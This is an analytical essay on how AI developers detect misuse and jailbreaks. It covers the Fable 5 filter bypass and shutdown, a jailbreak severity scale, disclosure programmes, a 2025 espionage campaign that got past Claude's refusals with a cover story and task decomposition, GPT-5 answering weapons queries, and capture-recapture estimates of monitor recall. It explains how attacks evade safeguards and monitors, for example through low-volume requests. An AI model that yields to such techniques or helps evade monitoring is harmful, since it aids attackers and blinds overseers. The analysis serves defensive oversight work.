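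Anthropic seems to have learned of the problem from others. In its statement on the evening of the order, the company wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It did not say, in that statement or in its later account, that its own monitoring had flagged the researchers.

The monitor may have missed the technique, or it may have registered the sessions and classified them as ordinary code repair, which is roughly what Anthropic thinks they were. If Anthropic is right, there was little misuse for the monitor to find. But the filter was supposed to block this kind of request, at least as part of the safety margin, and outsiders bypassed it within two days of release.

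### Two readings of the same bypass

The government worried that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method. That would have been real misuse that the company hadn't caught, which is much more serious than a demonstration by researchers.

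There is no public evidence for this suspicion. According to Financial Express, Anthropic told Semafor that officials had never raised Chinese access with it and that it blocks use of its products from inside China. The block is a weak defence, since a determined group can work from another country or through a foreign subsidiary. Anthropic's claim that officials never raised the issue matters more, because the company could have searched its stored logs for the group if they had told it what to look for.

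The two sides also disagree about how much warning the company had. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company had 90 minutes to remove the model and had not heard of any national security threat before then. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" that followed hours of begging the company to cooperate, according to NDTV.

Anthropic's main defence was that the technique gave attackers nothing new. The company tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration.

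Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Moussouris found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. She didn't consider it a real bypass, because defenders need a model that can fix a bug, explain the fix and test it. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, and Techzine later counted more than a hundred signatories. They wrote that models of this class are good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. Senator Mark Warner accepted that export restrictions may sometimes be justified, but objected that the government had no transparent process with consistent standards.

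The letter's signatories also complained that the order did not cover comparable OpenAI models. The government's caution soon extended to OpenAI as well, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports a decision to restrict access to GPT-5.6.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the demonstration itself was harmless, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. The researchers used known flaws and ones they had planted, so their test could hardly have shown whether Fable would also find flaws that no other model can. Testing that would require using the same technique on difficult, unknown flaws and comparing the results with those of Mythos 5, which lacks Fable's cyber filters. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos-class models, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

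The public evidence favors Anthropic's view of how severe the reported bypass was. The government may have reasonably worried about the next bypass, but officials have not made public enough evidence to justify shutting down a model with so many users for nearly three weeks.

### The repair and what it cost

Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier with help from the government. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the Center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

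The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, and users had already complained that Fable was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behavior would make the model worse for defence. She was largely right about the harm to defensive work, at least until Anthropic revised the filters in September. In a later post, she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders while adversaries keep working.

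The figure of over 99% applies to one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would work against a new one.

Anthropic made several of the other changes to hear about that next technique sooner. It opened its HackerOne programme, set up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and promised to notify government officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Anthropic presumably expects its own monitor to miss some jailbreaks, given how much it invests in receiving reports.

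### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

During the dispute, the two sides had no shared way of saying how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

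| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused | The attacker's existing tools can already do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone with little skill at prompting can turn it into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
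| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0, however easy it is to find and use.

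Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak that let a model find it today would be level 0, because every security scanner now detects the flaw and attackers would gain nothing from the model's output.

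The Fable dispute is largely about this first axis. The technique belongs at level 0 if weaker models could do everything it unlocked. But if it could also have unlocked Fable's more advanced abilities, it might have scored high, since it was easy to use and someone found it within two days.

Ranking jailbreaks by severity level is a sensible way for a developer to decide what to fix first, but the level is a poor measure of how well a safeguard works. A jailbreak's severity can fall without any repair if other models become as capable. A new technique demonstrated on an easy target may also score zero even though it reveals a general weakness in the filter. Assessors who notice the weakness can raise the level to account for it.

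Another problem with the discoverability axis is that a jailbreak scores low if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, even though an attacker could still find the same technique independently. A company could therefore lower its own severity ratings by making its testers sign strict confidentiality agreements.

In their AI Frontiers article on jailbreak disclosure, Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to join in, with similar standards for other catastrophic risks. But they object to developers doing the grading. Developers generally judge the severity of jailbreaks reported to them, often by unpublished rules, and they have an incentive to play down successful attacks. A shared scale makes these judgements easier to compare, but developers are still judging attacks on their own models.

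### Reporting a jailbreak to a developer

Outsiders find some of the attacks that monitors miss, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that reporting them is often difficult. Both have a stake in this, since Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has tried to report jailbreaks himself.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the developer grades their submissions against criteria they can't see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave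 think outside pressure explains why the cyber channel is more open, because Anthropic opened it after the government shut Fable down.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google relies on feedback buttons and forms inside its products, where a researcher can report a particular answer but has no place to explain the method that produced it. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed that address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

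Google's reason is that these problems take long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme isn't the right way to handle them. That may be true of making models robust in general, but it's a weak reason to refuse reports of particular jailbreaks. Anthropic fixed the Amazon technique in under three weeks, and a few examples of a new attack can be enough to train a filter against its variants.

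Confidentiality has a purpose, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it makes it available to every attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but propose a time limit, as in computer security, where researchers traditionally stayed silent for a few months and then published. Permanent silence is risky because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and current agreements don't clearly allow the finder to warn the second company. Some researchers refuse to sign these agreements and instead post their findings on social media.

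They hope an independent clearinghouse will eventually receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and publish statistics, including how long each fix took. The idea is based on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

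### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic was the first to notice the best-known case of misuse, which involved its own product. In November 2025 it disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making decisions at a few important points.

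The attackers persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless by themselves. This combination of a cover story and a decomposition attack got past the model's refusal training. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It later expanded its detection and developed better classifiers for such activity.

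The group had broken into a small number of its targets before Anthropic stepped in. Anthropic's public account is less clear about when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long the monitoring took to detect it.

The case is evidence that a developer can catch a decomposition attack on a deployed model, which most laboratory tests cannot show. But the attackers made themselves conspicuous by sending thousands of requests at the campaign's peak, often several per second. A group that made a few requests a day from unconnected accounts would have been much harder to find, and the case provides little evidence about whether Anthropic would have found it.

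### GPT-5 users who got answers about weapons

In the second case, a developer caught misuse only after its model had answered. On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests were about poisons.

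Queries about poisons and bioweapons increased after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. OpenAI had internally flagged the new model, GPT-5, as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Business Today says safeguards blocked most of the requests, but some users got step-by-step answers that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Biology and terrorism experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of them "deadly accurate" (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*).

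OpenAI banned the users. The press accounts don't make clear exactly how OpenAI found them or how long each user kept their account after getting an answer, and they don't describe any attack that followed. It is also unknown how many of the users meant harm, since some may have been curious or testing the safeguards.

OpenAI didn't notify the authorities, and no US federal law required it to. The company told the Journal that it refers such queries to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days.

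It is less clear what OpenAI changed beyond the bans. The Decoder reports that employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, yet the company lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would also block health researchers. Catching more misuse usually means more false alarms, and OpenAI seems to have been reluctant to accept many more of them.

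OpenAI told the Journal that it can "identify and disrupt" attempts to get harmful biological information from its models. The bans suggest that it did identify these users, but it is doubtful that they disrupted anyone who had already received a full answer. In the espionage campaign, the attackers needed Claude at every step, so a ban interrupted their work even after some break-ins. A person who has received usable biological instructions may no longer need the account, so for biology, a monitor that catches every case a week later could be much less useful than a filter that catches half of them immediately.

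### Why threat reports can't give recall

Developers also publish threat reports on misuse they have found and stopped. In February 2026, OpenAI reported banning romance scammers, people behind influence operations, and users with links to law enforcement in China, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). One of the operations tried to smear Japan's first female prime minister. Some accounts used ChatGPT with social media and other tools, posing as a dating agency, law firms or American officials.

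One network in Cambodia ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that the scammers unusually combined manual prompting with an automated chatbot to trap their victims. In another case, OpenAI searched public sources and found online activity that matched some of the tactics a user had described to ChatGPT for targeting dissidents and critics around the world. Investigators could follow this lead outside the chatbot only because they had first noticed the user's conversations.

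Threat reports help developers learn what attackers do. Developers can train monitors on the reported cases, and other companies can look for the same people. Anthropic used the 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in this way. But nobody can calculate recall from the reports, because they contain only the cases that were caught.

The number of misuse cases a company reports does not show what share of misuse it detected. If two companies each report 90 serious cases, one may have caught 90% of 100 cases and the other 10% of 900. The second company's report could even seem more impressive if it caught the more dramatic cases. A rising count is also ambiguous, because misuse may have increased, monitoring may have improved, or the company may have decided to publish more. Companies also choose which cases to describe.

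Some misuse comes to light independently of developers' monitoring. The New York Times reported that members of Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria, had asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl comments that a good book on the subject would probably have helped them as much. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a more worrying report that the group trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and planning attacks. Because cases like these are not selected for having triggered a monitor, a developer can use them to measure recall by checking how many it had already found.

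### Estimating the cases that everyone missed

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the total from such a comparison. Ecologists use it to count animals they can't see all at once. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If two-thirds of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about two-thirds of all the fish.

Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 40 cases of serious misuse in a year. Outsiders, such as journalists and police, independently find 15, of which 10 are also on the developer's list. The monitoring therefore caught 10 of the outsiders' 15 cases, or two-thirds. If it caught the same share of all cases, the total is

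N = (40 × 15) / 10 = 60

The two lists together contain 45 different cases (40 + 15 − 10), so about 15 of the estimated 60 are on neither list. The monitor's estimated recall is 40 out of those 60, or 67%.

The estimate is rough because there are so few cases. A standard approximation puts the upper end of the 95% range at about 75 cases, and the lower end can't be below the 45 already found. The developer also has to match the lists correctly. If it doesn't realise that a journalist's anonymous source and one of its banned accounts are the same person, it will undercount the overlap and overestimate the total.

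A more serious problem is that the method assumes the two lists are independent. They often won't be, because careful attackers are harder for everyone to find than clumsy ones. Suppose the 60 cases in the example are fairly ordinary, and another 40 attackers used new techniques that neither the monitor nor any outsider noticed. Neither list would change, so the formula would still give 60, but the true total would be 100 and the monitor's recall 40%. Capture-recapture can therefore correct for ordinary misses, but it can badly underestimate novel attacks if they escape both searches.

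The estimate can also be too high. Researchers in a jailbreak programme usually submit only techniques that got past the safeguards, so their reports contain few that the monitor had caught. If only 3 of the outsiders' 15 cases were also on the developer's list, the formula would give 200 cases instead of 60, even if most of the increase came from how the researchers chose what to submit. A developer would get a better estimate from police investigations or victims' reports, because those start with the harm, whether or not a filter flagged the attacker.
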